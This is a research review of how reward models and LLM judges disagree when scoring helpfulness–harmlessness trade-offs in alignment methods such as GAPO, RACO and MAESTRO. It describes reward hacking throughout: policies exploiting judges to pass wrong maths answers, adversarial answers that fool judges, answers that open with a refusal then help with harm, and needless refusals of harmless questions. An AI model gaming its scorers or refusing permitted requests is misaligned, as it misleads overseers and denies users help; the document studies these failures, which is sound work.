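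A few sample answers suggest a possible reason why the two evaluators rank Rewarded Soups differently. When asked whether to skip paying a ticket, the harmlessness specialist replied "What do you mean?" and Rewarded Soups answered that it wasn't sure it understood the question. Both replies are harmless but useless. GAPO told the user that there was a warrant out for their arrest. PLC's answer began with "Yes", called ticket costs a form of unfair taxation, and then recommended paying all taxes and fees that the law requires. The researchers picked these examples, so they are weak evidence about the averages, but evasive answers would explain why Rewarded Soups ranks third for harmlessness with one evaluator and last or nearly last with the other.

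It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judge's instructions. Among the larger models, SOLO-R0 trails PLC by 0.57 points on the judge's harmlessness scale. If the judge took off two points for over-refusing in a quarter of SOLO-R0's answers, that would account for most of the gap, but the averages don't show how often this happened. Rerunning the judge without the sentence about false refusals would settle the question fairly easily.

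The harmlessness prompt that Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o also makes the harmlessness score partly a measure of helpfulness. It lists 14 kinds of harm to check for, from animal abuse to incitement to violence, then adds that when an answer already satisfies these points, "it has to try to bring more helpful information." A frontier drawn with these scores should show a milder trade-off than one drawn with a reward model that learned harmlessness separately, even if the two evaluators agreed completely about what is dangerous.

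### Two versions of GAPO

The conflict in GAPO is between two settings of one method. The method uses each objective's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that objective fastest. It divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, then finds a combination that improves all the objectives. Li and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the improvements are proportional to the original gradient lengths raised to p. If the gradient for helpfulness is twice as long as the one for harmlessness, helpfulness improves twice as fast with p = 1 and four times as fast with p = 2.

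The training reward models put the two versions close together:

| Policy | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |

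On both datasets, p = 1 is more harmless and p = 2 is more helpful, so neither dominates. The unweighted average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores is 7.70 for p = 1 and 7.24 for p = 2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 11.19 and 11.23 on HH-RLHF. To prefer p = 2, a user would need to give helpfulness more than 85% of the weight on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only more than 44% on HH-RLHF.

GPT-4o compared each policy with the starting model, and p = 1 came out clearly ahead. Li and colleagues write that p = 1 "significantly surpasses" p = 2. They contrast this result with their reward-model results and present it as evidence for p = 1, but they report no significance test and give the win rates only in charts. Their test sets are small, so the gap would have to be large to rule out chance.

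If the gap is real, the difference between scores and win rates does not explain it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both versions score at least five points higher than the starting model for harmlessness, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, leads of that size give win rates above 99%. The calculation is rough because the scores are averages over many answers, but converting them to win rates should bring the two versions closer together, and they were further apart when GPT-4o judged them.

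The use of separate prompt sets for the two objectives in the GPT-4o evaluation probably doesn't explain the disagreement either. Li and colleagues split HH-RLHF in the same way for the reward models, with 6,240 prompts for helpfulness and 2,312 for harmlessness. The reward models still scored the versions nearly equally. The remaining possible explanations are the particular prompts, GPT-4o's preferences, or noise.

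In GPT-4o's judgments, p = 1 was also competitive with each of the two specialists on that specialist's own objective. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness specialist's reward-model score was more than five points above that of p = 1 on harmlessness, and the helpfulness specialist's was two points above it on helpfulness. A balanced policy therefore appears to give up a great deal if only the reward scores are considered, but hardly anything if only the win rates are. In this case the conversion to win rates could well be responsible for the difference, because it compresses large leads.

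Both evaluators rate p = 1 above Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximises helpfulness within a limit on harm. The 2023 evaluation of Safe RLHF used ratings from both people and GPT-4.

The table contains one more reversal, which occurs under the same reward models. The helpfulness specialist has the highest helpfulness score on PKU-SafeRLHF, so it is on the frontier. On HH-RLHF, it scores below both versions of GAPO on both objectives. All of these policies were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Changing the prompts therefore took a policy off the frontier, as changing the judge did in Tan and colleagues' results.

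### RACO's frontiers and GPT-5.1's verdicts

RACO is the only method of the four that trains without any reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. RACO adds a correction for cases where the objectives pull in opposite directions, and limits the correction according to the user's weights. Chen and colleagues compared it with two rivals. DPO LW simply adds up the weighted losses, and AMoPO adjusts the weighting during training. DPO LW is a relative of MODPO, a method from 2023 that brought DPO to several objectives but still needed reward models for some of them. (Li, Du and colleagues found that MODPO's frontier fell well short of HoE's on safety data.)

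For safety, Chen and colleagues scored answers with two models from the Beaver project, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They trained four starting models at five weightings each. They report that RACO had the better trade-off on all four and was the only method that consistently balanced the objectives on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct.

They then had GPT-5.1 choose between RACO's answers and each rival's, considering both objectives but putting harmlessness first. These are RACO's win rates in percent, by the weight given to helpfulness during training. An asterisk marks results that differ significantly from a tie at the 5% level.

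| Starting model | Rival | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | DPO LW | 63.9* | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AMoPO | 78.9* | 59.0 | 66.3* |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DPO LW | 57.8 | 64.5* | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMoPO | 43.4 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | DPO LW | 47.6 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | AMoPO | 45.8 | 47.0 | 63.9* |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | DPO LW | 57.8 | 59.0 | 70.5* |
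| Gemma3-4B-Base | AMoPO | 66.3* | 71.1* | 76.5* |

The asterisks depend on the number of prompts, which the description of the evaluation omits. The number was almost certainly 83, because all 24 win rates match a whole or half number of wins out of 83 when rounded to two decimals. The half-wins presumably come from ties. Chen and colleagues also took their judging instructions from Safe RLHF, whose red-team set has 83 prompts, according to Li and colleagues.

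With 83 prompts and few ties, RACO needs a win rate of about 61% to be distinguishable from an even match. Nine of the 24 results are distinguishable, all in RACO's favour, and about one would be expected by chance. Four remain so after a strict correction for running 24 tests: three on Gemma3-4B-Base and one against AMoPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. If ties were common, the margins of error would be narrower and a few more results might count. Six win rates are below 50%, but none is low enough to show that RACO lost.

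All six are on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct, the two starting models on which the Beaver scores favored RACO most. In the judge's comparisons, RACO barely beat its rivals on these models, with average win rates of 54% and 51%, compared with 62% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 67% on Gemma3-4B-Base.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that when harmlessness has most of the weight, the rivals give up a lot of helpfulness for a little more harmlessness, and a judge told to put harmlessness first rewards them for it. This fits Gemma3-4B-Instruct, where RACO does better against both rivals as the weight on helpfulness rises, but not Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where RACO does best when that weight is lowest. The prompts also favor harmlessness, because red-team prompts are designed to draw out unsafe answers and leave less opportunity for helpfulness to count.

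The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other. RACO's frontier can lie further out than a rival's even if RACO's policy at a given weighting does not dominate the rival's at the same weighting. If RACO's policy is more helpful and slightly less harmful than the starting model, while the rival's is safer still but much less useful, both can be on the combined frontier, and a judge that strictly prioritizes safety will choose the rival's. In that case, the evaluators disagree about which point is best overall.

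Where the evaluators agree, the answers make the reason easy to see. Chen and colleagues print replies from versions of Gemma3-4B-Base, trained with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, to a user who plans to break the brakes on someone's bicycle. AMoPO's version called it "a great plan" and later suggested discreetly making the brakes less effective. RACO's version told the user not to do it, said it was illegal, and suggested talking to the person or reporting the problem. RACO won 76.5% of comparisons with AMoPO at this setting.

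### Both evaluators without a shared test

Some recent papers use both reward models and LLM judges but have them score different things. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) steers a model while it writes, with no extra training. In one test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers to 945 queries, each with four randomly assigned preferences. A second test used two reward models, for helpfulness and humour, to trace a frontier on HH-RLHF. MATO succeeded on both tests, which is encouraging for the method, but the prompts and objectives differed, so the results don't measure whether the evaluators agree.

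MATO does contain a third kind of scorer. It rates each word by how much more likely the model is to write it when the prompt states a preference:

score = β × log(probability with the preference in the prompt / probability without it),

where β is a fixed positive number. Luo and colleagues report that this score rises with alignment quality, so a model's own word probabilities can apparently stand in for a separately trained reward model to some extent.

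The GPT-4o scores can also rank methods differently depending on how researchers combine them. On Llama-3.2-1B, a method called Linear Alignment averages 2.78 out of 5 across the four preferences, the same as the unmodified model. But 37% of its answers score at least 3 on all four preferences, compared with 21% for the unmodified model. Listing the preferences in the prompt gives a higher average, 3.07, but only 31% of answers score at least 3 on all four. The choice between prompting and Linear Alignment therefore depends on whether someone cares more about the average or about meeting every preference at least adequately.

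*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) used an even wider range of evaluators, with three reward models and several versions of GPT-5. It tested whether choosing training pairs carefully works better than choosing them at random, and plotted win rate against the change in accuracy on standard benchmarks. With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, random choice gave higher win rates and careful choice preserved accuracy better, so neither dominated. With the reward model DeBERTa and the small model Gemma-2B, random choice lost 12 points of accuracy on average and careful choice lost less than half a point. Each evaluator also supplied the training labels for the policies it scored, so the evaluators scored different policies and never rated the same answers. The difference between these results therefore doesn't show that the evaluators disagree.

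### The cases compared

| Study | Reward-model scores | Judge | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Training scorers; six policies at two model sizes | DeepSeek-V3.2; component scores on 500 prompts, no baseline | PLC best at equal weights; 13 of 15 pairs on helpfulness | Frontier membership and exchange rate; only 9 of 15 pairs agree on harmlessness |
| Li and colleagues | Training scorers; about 8,200 PKU-SafeRLHF and 8,600 HH-RLHF prompts | GPT-4o; component comparisons with the starting model on 129 and 83 prompts | GAPO with p = 1 beats Safe RLHF | p = 1 and p = 2 close under reward models, p = 1 clearly ahead under the judge; possibly frontier membership |
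| Chen and colleagues | Beaver models, not used in training; five weightings | GPT-5.1; overall verdicts against two rivals, harmlessness first, apparently 83 prompts | RACO ahead on Gemma3-4B-Base and, less consistently, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Best point overall, on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct |
| Li, Du and colleagues | Partly training scorers; seven weightings on two datasets | GPT-4; win rates against the base model, averaged over three qualities | Ranking of methods, by the authors' account | Hidden by the averaging |
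| Luo and colleagues | Helpfulness and humour on HH-RLHF; six weightings | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5; four preferences for each of 945 queries | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Oh and colleagues | Three reward models, each scoring policies trained on its own labels | GPT-5 models, also scoring policies trained on their own labels | Not comparable | Not comparable |

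## What training against a scorer does to its frontier

Tan and colleagues drew their frontiers with the same reward models they had used to train the policies, as did Li and colleagues. This is common practice, but it makes a frontier hard to interpret, because part of a policy's high score may come from overoptimisation, or reward hacking, where the policy learns to produce whatever the scorer overrates.

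Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effects of optimising against a scorer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. Optimisation first raised the gold model's score and then lowered it, following predictable scaling laws. The same year, Moskovitz and colleagues added constraints to the optimisation in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe constrained methods as often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings.

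A falling gold score is enough to diagnose overoptimization when there is one objective, but not when there are several, because helpfulness is supposed to fall as the weight moves towards harmlessness. With several objectives, the warning sign is a drop in helpfulness with no improvement in the harmlessness score from a held-out scorer.

### How fast true quality changes

Most of the reinforcement-learning methods in these papers penalise a policy for drifting from its starting model. Lee and colleagues write out the ideal result of such training. Each answer keeps its probability under the starting model, multiplied by an exponential of its weighted score and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

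π_t(y) = π_0(y) · exp(t w·r(y)) / Z(t)

Here r(y) is the list of scores for answer y, w·r(y) is their weighted total, and Z(t) is the rescaling factor. The optimisation pressure, t, is one divided by the penalty coefficient. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula makes the effect of pressure easy to calculate.

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to t. The derivative of log Z(t) is the current average of w·r, so the log-probability of each answer changes at the rate

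w·r(y) − E[w·r].

Answers that score above the policy's current average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Now let h(y) be the true quality of an answer. Its average is the sum of π_t(y)h(y) over all answers, and differentiating that sum gives

d/dt E[h] = E[h · (w·r − E[w·r])] = Cov(h, w·r).

True quality therefore rises only while it correlates positively with the weighted score. If we replace h with w·r, the rate becomes the variance of w·r, which is never negative, so more pressure never lowers the weighted total on the training scorers. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to state when a proxy improves while true value stalls or declines.

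The covariance is computed across answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts, so a scorer gets credit only for telling good answers to a prompt from bad ones, not for telling dangerous prompts from innocent ones. The covariance also depends on the current policy and can change sign as the policy changes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) illustrates this with a traffic simulation in which the optimised policy made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. The reward had tracked good driving in ordinary traffic, but it stopped doing so under this policy because human drivers hardly ever behave that way.

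*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives the total change in true quality, h, after a finite amount of pressure as the covariance, under the starting policy, between h and the ratio π_t/π_0. Under strong pressure, this ratio is very large for a few answers that the starting model hardly ever writes, so a sample of its ordinary answers is a poor basis for forecasting where training will end.

According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once as pressure grows. The theorem covers policies of the form above and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad, because the average can turn more than once if quality rises, falls and rises again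 along the proxy's scale. For policies of the form above, the conclusion does hold when quality turns at most once along that scale. The theorem applies to one weighting at a time, so it doesn't limit the number of turns along a frontier.

### What happens near the ends

With two objectives, the covariance splits into w₁Cov(h, r₁) + w₂Cov(h, r₂). In the middle of the frontier, optimization pressure is divided between the two scorers' errors. At either end, it all falls on one scorer's errors, and the other scorer no longer counteracts them.

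To move along the frontier, hold t fixed and shift weight from helpfulness to harmlessness. True quality then changes at the rate

t · Cov(h, r_harmless − r_helpful).

For the training harmlessness scorer, this rate equals t times its variance minus its covariance with the helpfulness scorer. The two scorers usually rank answers in opposite orders, and Lee and colleagues put their rank correlation at about −0.65 on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. When the covariance is negative, the rate is high, and the frontier will be long when measured by the training scorers. It will be long under a held-out harmlessness scorer only if that scorer also separates, in the same direction, the answers on which the two training scorers disagree.

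Refusals show how serious this problem can be. Suppose half of the test prompts are harmful and half are benign. The training harmlessness scorer gives every refusal 1 and every answer 0. A held-out scorer gives 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and −1 otherwise. A policy that refuses everything averages 1.0 on the training scorer and 0 on the held-out one. A policy that refuses only the harmful requests averages 0.5 and 1.0. The two scorers rank the policies in opposite orders, and training favours the one that refuses everything.

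The formula above shows where along the frontier this begins. We add a helpfulness scorer that gives answers 1 and refusals 0, and start from a model that refuses 50% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones. We set t to 5, which matches the penalty coefficient of 0.2 that Lee and colleagues used. With weight w on harmlessness, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(5(2w − 1)) on every prompt.

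| Weight on harmlessness | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests answered | Training harmlessness score | Held-out harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 | 82% | 81% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 49% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 11% | 0.94 | 0.11 |

All four policies are on the frontier under the training scorers, because each increase in the harmlessness weight raises one score and lowers the other. On the held-out score, the policy with a weight of 0.65 dominates those at 0.8 and 1.0, since it is more harmless and answers more benign requests. Results get worse past about 0.65 because the policy already refuses most harmful requests by then, so raising the weight further mainly makes it refuse more benign ones.

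If at least 95% of the prompts were harmful, the held-out score in this example would keep rising no matter how strong the pressure.

### MAESTRO's held-out test

MAESTRO trains one policy for every weighting and uses an adversary to choose which weightings it trains on. The adversary is a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that sum to one. In each round, the policy answers a batch of eight prompts with weights drawn from this distribution, and an update shifts the distribution towards the weightings on which the policy scored worst. The policy then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution. The update uses something close to each score's rank within the batch, so a scorer that gives larger numbers doesn't dominate.

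On BeaverTails, this worked as Lee and colleagues hoped. At each method's worst weighting, MAESTRO's weighted score for harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76, against 0.41 for the next best method, Bone Soups. But the training scorers determine which weighting counts as worst, so the adversary adds no extra training on a weighting that scores badly only under some other scorer.

That is a good reason to use a held-out test. In one published in October 2026, reward models that had played no part in training rescored every method's answers. MAESTRO's frontier stayed outermost on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, while Rewards-in-Context's collapsed on both.

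MAESTRO's result is fairly strong evidence that its lead isn't just a product of the two scorers it trained on, but weaker evidence that it avoided overoptimisation. Its closest rivals are also reinforcement-learning methods that trained on the same scorers. If MAESTRO and these rivals all overoptimised in the same way, their ranking could stay the same even though every frontier had moved inward.

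Lee and colleagues think Rewards-in-Context collapsed because it is fine-tuned on answers labelled with the training scorers' values and then prompted for high values, so it reproduces those particular scorers' behaviour. That may be right, but the reinforcement-learning methods optimised the same scorers directly, and one might have expected them to deteriorate more. Under the training scorers, Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails of the five methods compared, at 6.60, so the held-out scorers widened an existing gap there.

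Comparisons like this also depend on how much drift each method allows. Lee and colleagues prove that a single policy that ignores the stated weights and trains on an even mix of two objectives optimises for each scorer half as strongly as a specialist does with the same penalty coefficient. When they halved MAESTRO's coefficient to compensate, its frontier improved. But they also doubled the training controller's target drift, which they acknowledge may explain part of the gain. More drift can improve the frontier as measured by the training scorers, but it also leaves more room for overoptimisation.

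#### Yogurt and hunting

The HH-RLHF results contain a failure very similar to the one in the table. At weightings that favour harmlessness, the policies refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training harmlessness model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out model gave them negative scores. According to Lee and colleagues, this affected every method and made the harmlessness-heavy half of every HH-RLHF frontier get worse on both axes at once.

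The training scorer learned from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The better response in those comparisons was probably often a refusal, so a reward model can fit them quite well by giving refusals high scores whatever the question.

This may also explain part of the disagreement about harmlessness in Tan and colleagues' results, since they trained with the same two reward models. A reward model that scores non-answers too highly would rank their evasive harmlessness specialist first, so the disagreement could arise even with an ordinary judge, although the judge's instructions about needless refusals would also have contributed.

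Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the clean comparison because its prompts are "genuinely harmful" and refusing them is correct. This is mostly reasonable, but one of their BeaverTails examples is the hunting question that MAESTRO refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. Hunting is legal in many places, and the equal-weight answer looks better than a refusal.

Calling BeaverTails clean has a second problem. Nearly every prompt in it deserves a refusal, so a scorer that rewards all refusals will give almost the same results as one that rewards only justified refusals. This makes the known fault hard to detect. BeaverTails is good for testing whether MAESTRO handles harmful requests better than its rivals, but it is a poor test of whether MAESTRO sacrifices helpfulness unnecessarily to be harmless. HH-RLHF is more informative on that question, despite its faulty scorer.

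### Judges as training scorers

In the four studies compared earlier, the LLM judges evaluated only the finished policies, so training could not teach a policy to exploit them. The judges appeared not to overrate needless refusals, but that might change if their scores were used as the reward.

Mathematics is convenient for testing this because anyone can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The only reward was an LLM judge's verdict on whether the final answer was correct, and the judge didn't see the reference solution. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04. The judges' acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

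With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. With the strongest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the smaller policy's accuracy stayed at 33%, but the judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. Earlier in training, it had accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

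The training recipe could improve accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, although the smaller one made no detectable gain. Wang distinguishes the result of training against the judge from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues described, because there was no clear early phase in which the judge's reward helped. Randomly sampled answers did become more accurate early on, but in the runs Wang checked, this was mostly because the policies more consistently gave the answer they already favoured.

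#### A safety judge under pressure

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for safety in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Jev is a commercial judge that returns a probability for a fixed yes-or-no question, here whether a response meaningfully helps to cause harm. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On benign and general prompts, the policy was rewarded for not refusing.

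The researchers had two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, score the training answers without affecting the reward. The main measure was passed harm, the share of responses to harmful prompts that a reference judge labeled harmful but Jev passed as safe with at least 93% confidence. They compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

Passed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In the main run on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The policies therefore became safer, but in most runs Jev passed a larger share of the harm that remained, because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed.

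A small change to the reward reversed the good part of this result. In two other Llama runs, the policy received a reward of 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below one half and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have seen an improvement.

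The cut-off probably matters because it discards useful information. An answer that Jev scores as 49% likely to be harmful gets the same reward as one at 1%, so the policy gains nothing by moving further below the cut-off. Lee, Moon and colleagues also found that, for 92% of harmful prompts, all eight sampled answers got the same binary reward, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. With probabilities as rewards, the figure was 70–75%.

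Needless refusals appeared here too, despite the penalty for refusing benign prompts. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B refused 18% of prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark for over-refusal. After training with Jev's probability, it refused 48% in one run and 77% in the other. Llama's refusals on the same benchmark fell from 29% to 26% in one run and 16% in the other, so the method does not always increase needless refusals.

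Adding a reward for helpfulness on the benign and general prompts worked well for Llama. Its answers went from losing most comparisons with the starting model to winning 59% and 53% of them, and attack success dropped to 3.3% or less. The reward helped Qwen less, and the trained model still lost more than half of its comparisons and refused 70% and 27% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. A second objective can counteract the first scorer's errors, but only where its own scores penalize them strongly enough.

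#### When the held-out scorer makes the same mistake

Lee, Moon and colleagues also trained Llama on the scores of WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and their two reference judges gave different results. Passed harm did not change under Qwen3Guard's labels, but under gpt-oss-120b's it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so with Qwen3Guard as the only held-out scorer, the experiment would have shown no increase in passed harm.

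Other scorers also share many of Jev's errors. On a human-labelled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses. The classifier Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of them, when about three would be expected by chance. Jev also confidently passed ten answers from late in training that people labelled harmful. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of those ten.

Overall, though, people considered only 13.3% of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had passed to be harmful, which suggests that the reference judges overstated how much harm was passed by seven to nine times. The two annotators also often disagreed, and they never both labelled a confidently passed response harmful. Ten responses is a very small sample, and many of these cases are probably borderline.

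Policies can also learn to mislead judges they weren't trained against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges on its preferences. Policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict scored very well with the gold-standard judge by writing adversarial answers. The same answers also misled other LLM judges on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark.

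A held-out scorer is therefore most useful when its errors differ from the training scorer's. In MAESTRO's test, the held-out harmlessness model penalised the yogurt refusal, so it differed from the training scorer on that point, but it is unknown whether the two share other errors. Using several evaluators reduces the risk from shared errors, and a later section covers how to choose them.

### Accuracy before training and gains after it

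One way to choose a training scorer is to check its accuracy in advance. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which a reward model scores the preferred answer above the others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested how well ranking accuracy predicts a policy's gains from training. They trained four language models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models, and measured the gains with ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training.

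A scorer's ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the gain from training against it. Even with better measures, the rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer who picked the most accurate of the 13 scorers could easily end up with a worse policy than one trained on a less accurate scorer.

Part of the reason is that some ranking errors do more damage than others. As derived above, training makes an answer more likely only if its score is above the policy's current average. If a reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one but scores the worse one below that average, the worse answer will usually become rarer anyway. Shang and colleagues' "harm-aware accuracy" therefore ignores a ranking error when all the dispreferred answers score below the average, and it usually predicted gains better than plain accuracy did.

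Some scorer errors help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and everything else has −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer, and it can stay there for a very long time. If a faulty scorer gives the mediocre answer −1 instead, the policy moves directly toward the best one. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy, but they saw a related effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. Rewarding partial success sometimes taught the model to follow only the easier one.

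In the refusal example, one harm-aware accuracy figure for the harmlessness scorer can't describe both halves of the frontier, an implication that Shang and colleagues don't discuss. The policy's scores are weighted before they are averaged, so whether an error does damage depends on the weights. The harmlessness scorer always ranks refusing a benign request above answering it. Benign refusals become more common when that scorer's weight is above 0.5 and rarer when it is below 0.5, because the helpfulness scorer then outweighs the error.

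These results also have a weakness, because another reward model measured the "true" gain. Shang and colleagues report similar trends when a GPT judge measured the gains instead, which makes it less likely that the low correlations are specific to ArmoRM. Neither evaluator is a person, though, and a later section covers how well scorers predict gains that people would notice.

### Do multi-objective reward models resist better?

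A reward model that rates several qualities at once should be harder to exploit than one that gives a single score. For example, padding an answer might raise its helpfulness rating but should lower its conciseness rating. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small language model. They trained policies on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data, and used a larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard.

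Their simplest version averaged the scores of two separate models, one trained on overall choices between answers and one on ratings of individual attributes. In reinforcement learning, the gold score rose steadily. In best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 405, the averaged score did worse than the overall model alone. Detailed ratings are expensive to collect, so the attribute model had less data and was weak, and averaging let its errors into the final score.

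Their proposed method, SMORM, trains both kinds of scoring in one network, with a shared internal representation of the answer and a separate final layer for each. With SMORM, the gold score rose throughout both tests, even when they used only the overall score. Their explanation is that learning the attributes improves the shared representation, which makes the overall score harder to exploit. SMORM was also more accurate. In one comparison on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, it averaged 71.0 against 64.2 for the ordinary reward model, and most of the gain came from safety. Given Shang and colleagues' results, the higher gold scores after training are better evidence for SMORM than its ranking accuracy.

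SMORM's advantage may be smaller for stronger scorers. When Zhang and colleagues built the reward models on Mistral-7B and again used prompts from a different source, neither the ordinary reward model nor SMORM showed clear overoptimisation, although SMORM still reached higher gold scores.

Jointly trained reward models seem to resist overoptimisation better, at least when the goal is one overall score. Frontiers are a harder case, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. They argue that a policy has to do well on every attribute to raise the average, but this holds only while every attribute counts. At the harmlessness end of a frontier, nearly all the weight is on one rating, so a policy can ignore the others. The shared representation might still help there, but testing this would require training policies at those weightings and scoring them with a held-out evaluator.

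## How judge biases shift points on a frontier

A judge can misplace a policy on the plot even if nobody trained a policy against it. Length, formatting and stock phrases affect LLM judges' scores, though they often have little to do with the quality being scored. This bias would mostly cancel out if every policy had these features to the same degree, but they change along a frontier. As weight moves from helpfulness to harmlessness, long answers with headings and lists give way to short refusals that often open with an apology, so a bias towards any of these features changes the shape of the measured trade-off.

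### Length

Some of the preference for long answers is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier work that attributes the higher win rates of long answers mainly to this extra information. The bias is the preference that remains when the extra words add nothing. It probably arises because longer answers are usually more complete, so judges come to treat length as a sign of completeness.

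LLM judges used to have a severe bias against short answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite one chatbot's answers as briefly as possible, and the chatbot's score with a GPT-4o-mini judge fell by 63%. Putting a factual error into each answer lowered the score by only 13%.

Newer judges vary a lot in length bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. If ties count as half a win, a judge with a score of +0.44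 gives a padded policy a 72% win rate over an equally good, briefer one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much smaller effects, below 0.011 for all 21 judges on the MT-Bench benchmark, but cautions against generalising from one rubric and one measure of length difference.

With a judge like Llama 3.3, length bias pushes the helpfulness end of a frontier outward and lowers the helpfulness scores of brief refusals more than their missing content warrants. Harmlessness then seems to require giving up more helpfulness than it does. But points may move very little along the harmlessness axis. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, lengthened answers without changing their meaning and asked 11 judges which model's answers were safer. Win rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points with every judge.

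Reward models have length biases too, and not always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score correct solutions to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. DeBERTa was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was the verbose one and 50% when it was the concise one. For the newer Skywork-Qwen-8B, the figures were 71% and 85%. Frontiers scored by DeBERTa and Llama 3.3 could therefore agree simply because both models favour long answers.

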